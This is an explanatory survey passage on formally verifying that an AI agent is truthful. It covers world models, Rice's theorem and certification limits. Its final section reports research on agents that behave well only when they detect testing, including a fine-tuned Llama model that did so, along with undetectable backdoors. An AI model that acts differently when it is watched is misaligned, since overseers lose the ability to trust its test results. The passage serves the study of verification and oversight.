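| World model | Describes the system's surroundings and how it affects them | The tank's level, the inflow and the sensor's possible errors |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The agent says "full" only if the tank is at least 95% full |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | A proof that covers every case the model allows |

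The verifier may also prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or estimate one more accurately as it gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as one property a specification might require.

Verifying truthfulness would require an extensive world model, because the model has to cover everything relevant to the specification. If a robot must not damage walls, the model needs to describe the robot and the walls, but if an agent must say only true things, the model has to describe everything the agent talks about. It also has to link each sentence to the conditions that make it true. For "this medicine is safe for children", these include how the medicine affects children and what counts as safe.

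Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to err on the side of caution by allowing for more effects than can actually occur. For truthfulness, this can rule out every useful agent. If the model allows the sensor to fail at any time, any agent that says "full" based on its reading will say something false in some case, so only an agent that never relies on the sensor can pass.

A limit on probability avoids this. With the sensor from the calibration example and a tank that is full half the time, a verifier can prove that a "full" message has about a 90% probability of being true. But the result depends on the model's figures for the sensor and the tank, so someone has to measure them.

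Tegmark and Omohundro argue that organisations should run an advanced AI only if it provably meets their requirements, and give "never lies" as an example. They say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Specifying that an AI never lies is much harder, because the specification needs either a belief mapping or a model of everything the AI might discuss.

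### Does the proof apply to the world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of this approach, argued in 2024 that mathematicians can prove facts about symbols but not that the physical world behaves like them. A proof about the tank agent doesn't apply to a tank with a leak that the world model leaves out.

Supporters can accept this and still argue that a proof is worth having, since engineers also use imperfect models of bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding of engineering later reduced this to less than 0.4% per decade. A world model also doesn't have to describe everything. Developers can compare its predictions with measurements while the system runs, and switch to a safe mode when the two don't match.

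The comparison with bridges supports using models, but only where people know which forces matter and can measure them. People can plausibly do this for a tank, but it is much less plausible for an agent that gives advice about medicine, politics and personal relationships.

A safe mode is easy to design for an agent that only talks, since it can stop talking. It is harder to detect when the agent should switch to that mode. A gauge that jams at "full" while the tank is full looks normal until someone draws off some of the contents. By the time anyone notices the fault, the agent may have sent several false messages, and switching the agent off doesn't undo what people did in response.

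It is also hard to specify how an AI is allowed to influence people. A rule that lets an AI change someone's mind with good arguments might also let it manipulate them with carefully chosen facts, while a stricter rule might forbid nearly all conversation. The approach is therefore easier to apply to a robot that installs solar panels and speaks only from a fixed script than to a general chatbot.

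### No checker works for every program

Some limits remain even if the specification and the world model are perfect. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can read any agent's program and always determine correctly whether the agent will ever state a falsehood. We can take any program M and build this agent:

```
1: run M without sending anything
2: send "2 + 2 = 5"
```

The agent reaches line 2 only if M halts, so it is truthful exactly when M runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved this impossible, so no such checker exists.

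Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. We take a program Z that runs forever and does nothing visible, and choose a program R so that exactly one of the two has the property. We then build a program that runs M silently and behaves like R if M halts. If M runs forever, this program behaves like Z, so we could again use a checker for the property to decide whether M halts.

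Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must support every verdict with evidence a machine can check. If a program breaks a prohibition, such evidence always exists. For example, if an agent sends "2 + 2 = 5" after 5,000 steps, anyone can run it for 5,000 steps and see the message. But no set of rules can provide such evidence for every program that complies. If the requirement is to answer every question eventually, as in disclosure, no set of rules can provide evidence for all the programs that meet it, or for all the programs that don't.

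Even a short program can be hard to certify. Suppose an agent checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and sends "2 + 2 = 5" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and the gatekeeper would have to prove it to certify this agent as truthful.

A time limit makes the problem solvable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than running the program for the full time. His proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives before time is up is wrong.

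### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems apply to a gatekeeper that must give the right verdict on every program in a language that can express any computation. They don't rule out verifying a particular agent. The tank agent, for example, has 36 states, so a model checker can examine them all.

A gatekeeper can also accept only programs of a restricted form. Pérez-Acle's example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. A developer could do the same for truthfulness by accepting only agents that choose what they say from a list of proven statements.

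Restrictions like this can exclude many acceptable programs. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule that accepts a program only if it contains no forbidden operation, even one it can never reach. Among tiny programs, the rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of the safe ones with five.

He also tested 2.2 million random programs to see how often ordinary programs are unsafe. Only 1.6% were. For the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. These results don't apply to programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, because whoever writes them can delay the violation for as long as they like.

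Another option is to make whoever supplies a program or an answer also supply a proof. The gatekeeper then has to check the proof but doesn't have to find it. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends this on the basis of a theorem about complex cases. A case here consists of an input, an output and the policy the output should follow, all encoded as a string *x*. The complexity of *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough *n*, there is no proof of the statement

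*x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) > *n*

If there were such a proof, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the *x* from that proof. The program would be shorter than *n*, because it only has to contain the proof system's rules and the number *n*. But K(*x*) > *n* means that no program shorter than *n* prints *x*.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out proving that a case is both compliant and above that complexity, and proving the complexity is already impossible by itself. For example, if the policy is that a pump's speed must not exceed 1.2, a verifier only has to read the speed and compare it with 1.2, even if the sensor data in *x* is extremely complex.

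Some harder policies have compliant cases that a given proof system can't certify because no proof exists in that system. Supplying a proof with each case helps only when a proof exists but would take the verifier too long to find.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

If nobody supplies a proof, an outside observer can only test the agent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows what such tests can't establish. His argument makes three assumptions:

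- The tests cover a finite set of situations.
- An agent may respond to signs that it is being tested.
- Two agents exist that behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

Both agents then produce each possible set of test results with the same probability, so no test of this kind can tell them apart. Suppose an inspector watches the tank agent for a week with a laptop connected to the network. The inspector would see the same messages from a version that always reports what it believes and a version that does so only while the laptop is connected.

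The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Its practical importance depends on whether such agents are realistic. Santos-Grueiro built one by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that this was a test, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer can also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it.

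An agent can behave differently in tests only if it can tell them apart from normal use. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as a bound:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about being tested)

The left-hand side is the largest possible difference between an action's probability in tests and its probability in normal use. The information is measured with natural logarithms and is zero if tests and normal use look identical to the agent.

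Even a small leak allows a large difference between behaviour in tests and in normal use. If the information is 0.005, the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, so an agent that never lies in tests could still lie in 10% of cases in normal use. To reduce this to 0.1%, the information would have to be at most 0.0000005.

Testers can avoid the problem by checking messages from normal use, chosen at random after the agent has sent them. If one message in 1,000 were false, a sample of 3,000 would contain no false messages only about 5% of the time. Finding none in such a sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 messages was false during the period sampled.

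This still doesn't prove that the agent is truthful. The sample could easily miss a lie the agent tells once a year, and the agent may change its behaviour after the period ends. The testers also need an independent record of how full the tank was when the agent sent each message, because the message alone doesn't show whether it was true.
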